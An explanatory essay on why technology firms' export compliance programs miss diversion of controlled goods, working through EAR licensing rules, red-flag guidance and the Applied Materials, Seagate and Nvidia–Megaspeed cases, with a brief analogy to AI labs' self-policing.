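# Why export compliance programs at technology firms fail to catch diversion, and what that implies for AI labs that police themselves

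## What an export compliance program is meant to do

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial goods, including AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations, but the firms that sell the goods do most of the day-to-day checking. An export compliance program is the staff, rules, checks and records a firm uses to try to keep its sales within the law. It mainly guards against diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use other than the one declared or allowed.

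### One order for AI servers

The parts of a program are easiest to see in a single sale. This example is invented, but the rules in it are real. A data-center company in Malaysia asks a US server maker for 200 machines, each with eight advanced AI chips. The order is worth $60 million, and the company wants it delivered within ten weeks.

An account manager in sales takes the inquiry and asks what the servers are for, where they will be installed and who owns the buyer. The buyer says they are for a cloud service at a site in Johor and that its parent company is in California, and the account manager enters this in the order system. Nobody has verified these answers yet, but almost every later check will depend on them.

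The order then goes to a licensing specialist in the trade compliance team, who finds the servers' entry on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled items. The specialist then works out whether the sale needs a license, meaning permission from BIS. Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. That requirement does not apply if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports. If the parent is in China, the sale needs a license wherever the servers go.

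According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller supplying a data center that rents out computing power also needs a license if the seller knows the site will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing speed.

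The specialist therefore depends on an analyst to check the buyer. The analyst runs the names of the company, its owners and its directors against government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names organizations that nobody may send controlled items to without a license. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes a list of foreign persons judged a threat to national security and foreign policy, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Screening software matches names, so it will not find a front company recently registered under a new name. To find one, the analyst has to do due diligence, an inquiry into who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods.

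Now the buyer asks the seller to invoice a reseller in Singapore. The reseller becomes the buyer on paper, while the Malaysian company remains the end user, the organization that will use the machines. The reseller's shipment from Singapore to Johor is a reexport, a shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another, and those rules still apply to it. Someone at the server maker, typically a manager of distributors, has to know that the reseller will ship the machines on and where they will go.

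A logistics clerk books a freight forwarder, and either the clerk or the forwarder files an electronic record with US customs. The record carries either a license number or the letters NLR, which *Part 772* of BIS's EAR defines as a certification that the shipment needs no license. According to BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*, the exporter remains responsible for the accuracy of the information it gives the forwarder and will be the first focus if a violation occurs.

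After the servers arrive, the seller knows only what its service staff happen to see. An end-use check is a visit to confirm that delivered goods are in the right place and with the right user. The Commerce Department has statutory power to make these visits, and a seller can make its own if the contract allows. Suppose a field engineer goes to Johor for a routine repair and finds half the racks empty. The engineer has to tell someone with the authority to hold the next shipment, even if the sales department objects. The firm's lawyers then have to decide whether to make a voluntary disclosure, in which the firm reports its own possible violation before the authorities find it.

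A sale therefore passes through six controls in order: reading the rule, checking the buyer, tracing resale, inspecting delivered goods, acting on warnings and telling the government. These controls are less independent than they look. If the story about the Californian parent is false, for example, the licensing specialist will apply the right rule to the wrong facts, the customs record will repeat the error, and the file will show no sign of a problem.

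### What makes the seller liable

If the servers end up in Shenzhen, the legal consequences for the seller depend partly on what its employees knew, though less than one might expect.

Civil penalties have the lowest threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, the Secretary of Commerce can fine a person for each violation, with no general requirement to show intent. The statutory maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the first figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For a $60 million order, the maximum fine is $120 million. The Secretary can also revoke licenses or bar the firm from exporting, and a full denial order makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with the firm. For a company that depends on foreign sales, that may well be worse than the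 fine.

In a case about the carrier FedEx, the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, noted that some export violations require willfulness or knowledge, while others fall under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. A server maker that ships without a required license because its specialist misread an entry has broken the law, even if the specialist was careful.

Other prohibitions, including the new data-center control, apply only to someone who has knowledge. It is unlawful, for instance, to sell, transport, finance or service an item knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. For a seller deceived by a customer, these prohibitions matter most. If the parent really is Californian and the Malaysian company secretly ships the servers on to China, the seller needed no license for the sale it believed it was making, and much of its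 legal exposure depends on what it knew.

BIS's definition of "knowledge" is broader than the everyday one. It includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS or a court can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. So the government does not have to show that anyone told the account manager where the servers were going.

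BIS explains how a firm should behave under this standard in its "know your customer" guidance, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. The central idea is the red flag, a fact about a buyer or an order that should make the seller ask more before shipping. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others fit the server order better:

- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
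- The final destination on the order is a freight forwarder.
- The customer has little or no business background, or offers cash for something very expensive that buyers normally finance.
- The order comes through a distributor and the seller cannot tell who will own or use the equipment.
- A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with an organization on the Entity List.

The list had 29 entries in early 2026, and it changes. One entry, on cloud services for training AI models, depended on a classification for model weights that BIS abolished in November 2026. BIS has suspended another entry, on buyers whose owners are on the Entity List, until January 10, 2027.

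If no red flag appears, the seller may rely on what the customer says. BIS states that exporters then have no affirmative duty to verify the customer's statements or "go behind" them, unless the EAR expressly requires it. If a red flag does appear, the seller has to inquire and then reassess all the information. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait, because a firm that ships anyway runs the risk of having had "knowledge".

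The weakness of this arrangement is that a firm that hears less has fewer red flags to resolve. BIS tries to address this with a rule against "self-blinding". For example, a firm must not have its sales force ask customers to withhold the end use, and BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. The guidance also warns that the law can impute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If a salesperson in a large company's foreign branch knows who the real customer is, the law may treat the company as knowing too, even if nobody in the compliance department does.

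For AI chips, the duty to investigate customers now applies even without a red flag. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to look closely into who their customers are, and to find out whether anyone in China or the other embargoed countries owns or controls them, even through intermediate companies. The older guidance allows for express requirements like this one. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 2027, so its details may change.

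Criminal liability requires willfulness, which means roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil and criminal cases can run together. The law firm DLA Piper's *Cadence case signals DOJ and BIS priorities in export control compliance* (2025) describes how Cadence, a chip-design software firm, resolved both at once in July 2025.

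### The eight elements

The EAR generally do not require the server maker to have a compliance program. Congress asked the Commerce Department to publish best practices for programs that firms adopt "on a voluntary basis", and BIS lists "not required by the EAR" among the excuses a compliance manager may hear from a reluctant chief executive. Firms build programs because they are liable for the violations a program could prevent.

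BIS's current list, in BIS's *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)*, has eight elements:

1. **Management commitment.** Senior managers support the policies in public, pay for the program and back the training.
2. **Risk assessment.** The firm looks for its own weak points regularly, at least once a year.
3. **Export authorization.** Written procedures cover jurisdiction (whether the EAR or another agency's rules apply), classification, licensing and screening.
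4. **Recordkeeping.** Named people keep the records that the EAR require.
5. **Training.** Employees learn the rules and keep up with changes, including support staff whose work touches exports.
6. **Audits.** Regular tests show how well people carry out the procedures.
7. **Violations and corrective action.** The firm has a way to handle a violation and to stop it from happening again.
8. **Building and maintaining the program.** Someone keeps it current and suited to what the firm actually exports.

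BIS ranks the first of these as the most important factor in a program's success. Its guidelines supply a model statement for the chief executive to sign and a form for every employee to sign each year. They also say compliance staff should have "sufficient authority and discretion". That authority is harder to secure than the signatures, and it is hard to tell from a manual whether a compliance officer can actually stop a $60 million shipment in the last week of a quarter.

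The elements cover the six controls unevenly. Export authorization covers reading the rule and screening the buyer in some detail. The element on handling violations covers warnings and reports to the government. Resale comes up under risk assessment, where BIS lists "unknown end-user" and "unaware of diversion risk" as common dangers. Inspecting delivered goods has no heading of its own, although it is the only control that involves examining the goods rather than paperwork about them.

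The eight elements also describe how a firm is organized, not whether it prevents diversion. A firm could have all of them in good order and still sell to a convincing front company. BIS will review a US firm's written program once for free, usually within 30 days. The review is useful to a small exporter writing its first manual, but it covers only the document and gives little assurance about shipments.

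### Three failures under one word

People use "diversion" for any case in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user. At least three different failures inside the selling company can lead to it, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Sometimes a firm misreads the rule and concludes that a sale does not need a license when it does, even though everyone involved knows where the goods are going and the papers are honest. The dispute over shipments by Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, was about a question of this sort. More due diligence on the buyer would not prevent such a mistake, but better legal advice or asking BIS before shipping might.

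Sometimes a buyer lies about its owners, its site or its plans, and the seller's staff believe it. The seller may have understood the rule perfectly but had no way to check the buyer's statements against evidence the buyer did not control, such as ownership records, a site visit or signals from the machines.

Sometimes insiders know about a violation and hide it, as employees of Cadence did when they used euphemisms to disguise dealings with a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Screening and training are weak protection against people who understand the rule and work around it. The firm needs auditors who do not report to the sales department, safe ways for colleagues to report what they notice, and someone senior who wants to hear from them.

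These categories overlap in practice. Prosecutors in the case over servers made by Supermicro charged insiders together with an outside broker. A "misreading" can be a convenient one that nobody at the firm cared to check. And because the law can impute an employee's knowledge to the company, a head office that believes its foreign branch deceived it may still be treated as having known what the branch knew. Who knew, and when, still matters in each case, because a firm that responds to an insider problem by buying better screening software has spent its money on the wrong fix.

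### How far to trust the records

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from legal papers, and the papers differ a good deal in weight.

A guilty plea, or a settlement in which the firm admits the conduct, is the strongest evidence because the firm has accepted the stated facts against its own interest. But lawyers for both sides negotiated the text, and it leaves out whatever neither side wanted included. The company also has an interest in an account that blames a few employees far from headquarters. Settlements with no admission deserve less trust.

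An indictment contains allegations that prosecutors have presented to a grand jury, which does not hear the defense, and a trial may prove them wrong. Similarly, a BIS charging letter opens an administrative case but does not decide it. A warning letter is weaker evidence still, since BIS treats it as a response to an "apparent" violation and not as a final finding that one occurred. Witnesses who testify to Congress give one side, and they do so under pressure. Law firms' summaries are useful and usually accurate about dates and sums, but their writers are also looking for clients and tend to conclude that every case calls for more compliance work.

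A harder problem is that all of these papers concern failures that somebody found. Suppose investigators discover ten diverted shipments from one manufacturer. The total would be about eleven if they catch nine diversions in ten, but about a thousand if they catch one in a hundred. The ten case files would be the same either way, so nobody can compute a failure rate from them. Successes are also missing, because no court records an analyst turning away a suspicious buyer. A program that stopped 500 bad orders and missed one can leave the same public record as a program that stopped none and missed one.

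The cases that surface are probably not typical of the rest, either. When prosecutors must prove willfulness, they need evidence of what people were thinking, which in practice means emails and chat logs. A scheme that insiders discussed in writing is easier to prove than one in which a careful buyer fooled everyone and wrote nothing down. Court records are good evidence that a control can fail in a particular way, but they probably make guilty insiders look more common than they are, and skilled outsiders less common.

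## Deciding whether a sale needs a license

A licensing specialist first has to determine whether US export law applies to the item. The Entity List and most other license requirements cover only items that are "subject to the EAR". If an item isn't, the buyer's identity usually doesn't matter.

If the item is subject to the EAR, the specialist looks for its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, and lists the reasons why the US government controls the item. The specialist checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether the destination alone triggers a license requirement. Goods that match no entry are labeled EAR99, and most buyers can receive them without a license. The specialist then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, since a listing can require a license for everything subject to the EAR, including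 EAR99 goods. BIS can also tell a single firm, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain items now need a license for a certain customer.

This is routine for a machine that one American plant builds and ships. It gets harder when production crosses borders, because an item can be subject to the EAR in any of four ways:

1. It is physically in the United States.
2. It is of US origin, wherever in the world it is now.
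3. It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25%. Exporters call this the de minimis rule.
4. It is foreign-made, perhaps with no US parts at all, but is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. This is the foreign direct product rule.

Suppose a machine exported from South Korea is priced at $4 million and contains $900,000 of controlled US parts. If the machine is foreign-made, its 22.5% US share is low enough for the de minimis rule to leave it outside the EAR. If it is of US origin, it is subject to the EAR whatever the percentage. So the specialist has to determine origin before calculating the US share. But the EAR define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made", according to the law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

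### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, got this question wrong on a large scale despite its experience with export licensing. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, issued in February 2026, the firm had about 34,000 employees, an export compliance program "tailored to its risk profile" and a history of over 1,100 license applications. Between 2020 and 2022 it filed more than 100 applications for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, and its subsidiaries.

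The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied built the implanters' core modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Before September 2020 it could ship them to SMIC without a license, because items classified as 3B991 did not need one for an ordinary Chinese customer. SMIC bought 180 Applied tools of various kinds between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion.

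In spring 2020 Applied was preparing in case the U.S. government restricted sales to SMIC and other customers as military end users. Its Global Trade Group, which interpreted the export rules for the firm, began discussing a "dual-build" process. Applied would partly build the modules in Gloucester and send them, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary, which until then had mainly refurbished implanters, would finish and test the modules and ship them to China.

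On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter requiring a license to send SMIC certain items, including anything classified 3B991, because of an unacceptable risk of military use. The Global Trade Group told senior executives the same day. The next day, a managing director at the subsidiary that made the implanters told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. On December 18, BIS put SMIC and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which meant that sending them any item subject to the EAR required a license.

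Applied now sought licenses to ship implanters directly from Gloucester, while hurrying the Korean route along in case BIS delayed or refused. Implanter sales to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021, with the applications still pending, a managing director called the situation urgent because competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately.

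The first dual-build shipment left Korea in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied had made 54 such shipments, worth about $118.5 million. BIS also charged two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, which brought the total to 56 violations and about $126 million. Applied used this process only for SMIC. It kept supplying every other implanter customer from Gloucester and expanded production there.

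Applied's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. The firm had written a checklist for deciding whether the Korean work had made a machine foreign, and the trade group's analysis relied heavily on labor hours. When a shipment met the checklist, someone overrode the block by hand. The checklist rested on a mistaken reading of the law, which the program applied consistently for more than a year. An auditor who tested only whether employees followed the procedure would probably have found nothing wrong.

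Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay the statutory maximum, $252,500,300. It must also complete two internal audits of its chip-equipment exports to China. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* notes that the suspension depends on payment and the audits, not on avoiding further violations.

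In its settlement announcement, BIS (2026) also said that the compliance employees and the senior trade and production executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for the company, but it did not say why they had left. The trade group itself supplied the legal theory that kept the sales going, so this was clearly not a case of a sales department overruling its compliance staff.

### The "substantial transformation" argument

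Applied took its test from customs law. Customs officials must decide which country a product comes from to charge the right tariff. Under the usual test, a product comes from the country where it underwent "substantial transformation", meaning that manufacturing gave it a new name, character or use. Officials may consider how complex the work was and how many hours it took.

Applied reasoned that assembly and testing in Korea had transformed the modules, so the finished equipment was foreign-made. It then concluded that, as foreign-made equipment, it contained too little controlled US content to be subject to the EAR, even though it was full of parts from Massachusetts. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, SMIC's place on the Entity List did not affect the de minimis calculation at the time. If Applied was right about origin, it had a plausible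 argument that the sales needed no license despite the listing.

BIS held that Applied was wrong about origin. The term "substantial transformation" does not appear in the EAR, and BIS said the equipment had been American from the start. Applied began production in Gloucester when SMIC placed an order, then shipped virtually everything needed to finish the equipment to Korea, including the foreign-made parts. Some modules were only stored there. The hours of assembly work in Korea did not matter, because US origin under the EAR does not depend on them.

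BIS also explained why the de minimis rule could not have helped. The rule covers US content "incorporated" into a foreign-made item, and in Korea there was no foreign-made item to incorporate the US parts into. Each implanter had two foreign components, an outer enclosure and a factory interface, which BIS accepted were outside the EAR. But they went straight from Singapore to SMIC's plants in China and never passed through Korea.

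Law firms disagree about whether BIS treated Applied's conduct as evasion. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes BIS as citing evidence of "active evasion". ArentFox Schiff writes that BIS did not accuse the firm of trying to evade the controls. The order fits the second account better, because BIS charged prohibited reexports and attempts but not evasion, and repeatedly described Applied's view as a misunderstanding. Applied Materials (2026) used the same word in its press release, which also reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. But both sides negotiated the settlement, so its wording is weak evidence of what anyone at the firm believed.

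### Seagate and the foreign direct product rule

Seagate, a Californian maker of hard disk drives, misread a different rule, the foreign direct product rule. BIS had put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still buy many goods made outside the United States. In August 2020 BIS tightened the rule to close much of that gap.

BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, from April 2023, explains how the new version worked. A foreign-made product needed a license if the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction, and if the factory or a "major component" of it was the direct product of certain US technology. Seagate inspected disks with a laser system that the system's manufacturer had developed from that US technology. BIS counted the system as a major component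 of Seagate's plants, so a drive made in one of Seagate's Asian factories needed a license for sale to Huawei even if it contained no American parts.

Seagate evaluated only the last stage of its manufacturing, although the rule required it to evaluate the whole process. It therefore left out machines used at earlier stages, such as those that etched and coated wafers in Northern Ireland and Thailand. BIS had written in the notice publishing the rule that equipment "involved in any of the production stages" counts as essential.

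Only two other companies in the world could make hard disk drives, and both stopped selling to Huawei. Western Digital said it had stopped in mid-September 2020 to comply with the new rules, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US senator asks hard disk drive manufacturers*. Toshiba confirmed to the Senate Commerce Committee Minority Staff that it had stopped too. Several chipmakers, including Micron and STMicroelectronics, also announced that they had halted shipments.

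Seagate took the opposite position in public. On September 14, 2020, its chief financial officer told a conference that the firm was "still going through the final assessment" but that nothing so far suggested it needed a license. At the same conference, a competitor said it saw no way to continue the sales without one. Within days Seagate was Huawei's sole supplier of drives. Its drive revenue from Huawei reached about $600 million in 2020, up from less than $400 million the year before, and in December the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement.

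Then, on January 27, 2021, the supplier of Seagate's etching and coating machines told Seagate in writing that it had made some of those machines with the specified US technology, and that using them in any essential production step would trigger the license requirement for Huawei. Seagate kept shipping, and seven weeks later it approved a $350 million temporary credit line for Huawei within minutes of the request.

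The sales ended on September 29, 2021. BIS counted 429 violations involving 7,420,496 drives, worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS (2023) said was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales.

### Were the rules too hard to read?

Some firms break these rules because they barely know them. Kharon (2026), a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls, describes Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that sold chipmaking brushes to SMIC subsidiaries. The company had no formal export compliance procedures, and a senior executive told BIS it had not known it needed a license. A basic compliance program would probably have prevented the violation.

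Applied and Seagate can't claim that kind of ignorance. Their best defense is that the rules were new or unclear and BIS had done little to explain them. I think the legal text gives Applied some real support for this defense.

Fenwick reports that industry widely used the customs test to determine origin under the EAR, and that BIS had published very little guidance on how to do so. BIS still has not said how much foreign content would make a product foreign. ArentFox Schiff asks, for instance, whether the result would have changed if the foreign parts had reached Korea from other countries instead of from Gloucester. Supplying SMIC from abroad was also not unlawful in itself, and BIS had not yet written the direct product rule that later covered some foreign-made chipmaking tools for SMIC. Applied did not have the Seagate penalty as a warning either, because its last charged attempt came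 nine months before that penalty.

Applied's defense looks weaker given what the firm knew. BIS had written to it about this very customer and this class of machine. Applied itself treated the implanters as needing a license when it shipped them from Gloucester. Its trade group had also acknowledged that controlled US parts could not go to SMIC from any other location. The defense therefore depended on Korean assembly turning parts that Applied could not ship into a machine that it could. This was optimistic even under the borrowed test because, according to Fenwick, US customs officials generally doubt that assembly alone transforms a product. BIS did not decide whether the Korean work would have passed.

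Seagate has the weaker argument on the text, since BIS's own notice addressed the point the company got wrong. In Seagate's favor, the rule was less than a month old when its finance chief spoke. The Senate Commerce Committee Minority Staff, though scathing about Seagate, also faulted BIS for failing to clarify the rule's scope. Competitors may have stopped just to be safe, so their caution doesn't prove they read the rule correctly. But they were giving up revenue, which should have made Seagate recheck its reading. The supplier's notice then gave Seagate specific facts about its own machines. By July 2021 Seagate was warning shareholders that it could not ensure regulators would accept its interpretations of the rules.

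Both firms could have asked BIS, either by requesting a written advisory opinion or by applying for a license and describing exactly how they made the product. Applied was already dealing with BIS over its SMIC applications, so it could easily have raised the Korean process. BIS's order doesn't mention Applied doing so, or any outside law firm's opinion on the theory, though either could have happened without being mentioned. Seagate officials told the Senate staff that the firm had never applied for a license to ship Huawei any items covered by the rule.

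Asking BIS does have drawbacks, since the firm may have to hold the sale for months and BIS may say no, after which the firm can hardly claim to have misunderstood. It is also disputed whether the law requires a firm to ask. Investors sued Seagate over its statements about the Huawei sales, and in May 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Seagate then sought permission to appeal on whether a firm with "reasons for concern" about the rule's scope must seek guidance from BIS, according to Midpage's *In re Seagate Technology Holdings* (2025). Not asking still proved expensive for Seagate, which a year later agreed to pay the investors $175 million, subject to court approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026). The law firm Orrick concluded in *$300 Million Seagate Export Control Penalty Shows New, Aggressive China-Trade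 Enforcement* (2023) that aggressive readings are especially risky in business with China, above all for rules on how far US controls reach abroad.

### What a reviewer should look for

Reviewers such as auditors or board members often can't redo the legal analysis, but they can more easily check dates and sales figures. They can list each decision that allowed goods to go to a restricted customer without a license, alongside the sales forecast for that customer. At Applied, this would have shown that managers sped up the Korean process the day after BIS's letter, when more than $100 million a year in implanter sales was at stake.

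It also helps to check whether the firm interprets the regulations the same way when it has nothing to gain. Applied changed its production process for only one customer, which is hard to explain on manufacturing grounds. The reviewer should also find out who wrote the criteria for manually releasing a blocked shipment, and whether anyone outside that group has tested them against the regulations.

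A firm that adopts a favorable reading of the rules just as a large sale is at risk may still be right. New restrictions prompt new legal analysis, and firms can lawfully move production abroad. An AI lab that interprets its own capability threshold shortly before a release may also be right. But if the firm neither got an outside opinion nor asked BIS, the reviewer should ask it to hold the next shipment until it has done at least one of the two.

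## Checking who the buyer is

Applied Materials and Seagate knew exactly who their customers were, but a firm that sells AI servers to a young cloud company in Southeast Asia often doesn't. Reading the rules correctly won't help the firm much if the buyer has lied about its owners.

Compliance staff screen names against government lists and use due diligence to look for what the lists leave out. Screening software can run on every order, but due diligence takes people and time, so firms tend to save it for customers who already look risky.

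### What a list can't show

Name screening works well against a listed organization that orders under its own name. Good software also catches former names, misspellings and different Latin spellings of Chinese names. But screening misses new companies because they aren't on the list yet. Anyone can register a company in Singapore within days, while officials have to notice it, investigate it and get several departments to agree before they can list it. By then its owners may have registered another.

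Hidden owners are even harder to identify. A company register usually names the immediate shareholder. If that shareholder is another company, registered in a place that doesn't publish ownership records, the register search can't trace ownership any further. A nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, looks the same in the register as a real owner.

Due diligence can get further because it draws on other kinds of evidence, such as accounts, past owners, the source of the money, staff and premises. In the invented Malaysian order for 200 servers, if each server draws 12 kilowatts, the site needs 2.4 megawatts before any cooling. An analyst who asks for the electricity contract and sees that it covers 1 megawatt knows that more than half of the servers can't run there. The buyer may have an innocent explanation, such as a second site, which the analyst can then ask to see.

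### The rule on companies that listed firms own

For most of the Entity List's history, a listing covered only the organizations it named. It did not cover their separately incorporated subsidiaries, although a listed parent was a reason for the seller to ask more questions. In September 2025, BIS issued an interim rule, known as the 50% Affiliates Rule, that extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms, directly or through other companies. The rule added the listed owners' stakes together, so if one listed firm held 30% of a buyer and another held 25%, the seller had to treat the buyer as listed.

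The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. BIS has said it will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so a different version could follow.

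For now, a seller may lawfully treat an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm as a separate company if nothing else requires a license, but it must still resolve any red flags. The rule that would restrict this is not in force. Even if it were, it would not cover a buyer in which listed firms held 49%, or one that a listed firm controlled through loans or contracts. Sellers would also have to calculate ownership shares, which they can't do without identifying the owners.

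### Most flagged customers are honest

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom divert its goods. Its checks flag 70% of the diverters and only 3% of the honest buyers, which sounds like a fairly good test. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real share of diverters among any firm's customers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 14 | 6 | 20 |
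| Honest buyers | 299 | 9,681 | 9,980 |
| Total | 313 | 9,687 | 10,000 |

Only 14 of the 313 flagged firms, or about one in 22, are diverters. Honest buyers outnumber diverters so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A flag is still very informative, because a customer picked at random had a one in 500 chance of being a diverter. Six diverters pass without a flag, and nobody will look at them again unless something else goes wrong.

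Someone then has to investigate 313 companies. At eight hours each, the work takes about 2,500 hours, or nearly a year and a half for one full-time analyst. If tracing foreign owners properly takes a week per company, the firm needs about seven analysts.

Because most flagged customers are legitimate, analysts also face pressure to clear flags quickly. A sales manager who complains that compliance is holding up a legitimate customer is right about 95% of the time, and an analyst who cleared every flag without reading the file would be right just as often. The analyst's mistakes might stay hidden for years, whereas a delayed order brings an angry call the same week. After clearing 50 honest firms in a row, even a careful person will probably read the next file less closely.

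Changing the threshold can reduce the number of investigations or the number of missed diverters, but not both. A stricter test that flagged 1% of honest buyers and half of the diverters would leave about 110 firms to investigate, but it would miss ten diverters instead of six. A looser test that flagged 10% of honest buyers and 90% of diverters would miss only two, but it would require more than 1,000 investigations.

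Concentrating checks where diversion is most likely helps more. Suppose ten of the 20 diverters are among 200 new cloud companies in countries with a known diversion problem. The original test flags seven diverters and about six honest firms among them. More than half of the flags are now correct, and 13 companies are few enough for analysts to spend several weeks on each, including a site visit.

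### Nvidia takes on Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud and data-center company, would have been in the smaller group when it sought to become an Nvidia customer in 2023. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Diversion has not been proven, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

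Much of what is public about Nvidia's side comes from two executives. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, gave a closed-door interview to leaders of two House committees on December 1, 2026, and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Tim Teter, the general counsel, gave the House committees a sworn interview on December 2.

A committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when it applied, and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter agreed that Nvidia's diligence process "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

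In Nvidia's defense, a new cloud company needs chips before it can sell computing time, so many honest ones have no revenue at first. Ownership also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a business splitting in two. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed had just split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors.

But BIS's list of red flags includes a customer with little or no business background, and a seller that sees only an apparent shell company as the customer's owner doesn't yet know who the real owner is. Together, these two facts called for at least some written questions. Corporate records connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment were also available, as *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reported, although past investment doesn't establish who controls a company today.

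Teter's answer doesn't show whether Nvidia's reviewers saw these facts and judged them harmless or never collected them. A firm would fix the first problem with better judgment or more cautious criteria, and the second with a longer questionnaire. Finding no red flags also mattered legally, because it relieved Nvidia of most of its duty to ask further.

Sales then grew quickly. World Trade Scanner, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office put the sales at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue in the previous year.

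By that point the base-rate problem was no excuse. Even a firm that can't investigate all of its thousands of customers in depth can investigate one that accounts for almost 2% of its main business.

The Cotton letter repeats press findings that Megaspeed's Malaysian and Singaporean offices were nearly empty, that its executives were mostly in China, and that US officials had seen controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Bloomberg found a gap between the data-center capacity Megaspeed declared and the amount of hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Boxed chips may be waiting for a building or a power supply, and a fast-growing company may buy ahead of its needs. Still, the capacity gap is the same kind of evidence as the electricity contract in the Malaysian example, and a seller needs no special powers to ask about it.

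Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that there were "many red flags" about Megaspeed, including what it said about its owners and its possible links to organizations under sanctions (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). Nvidia replied at the time that it had done its due diligence and found no evidence of diversion.

### From the first inquiry to the no-sell list

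The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a November 2026 joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Commerce carried out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, and Nvidia knew about them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter, Nvidia's counsel, also said that US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed around that time (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026).

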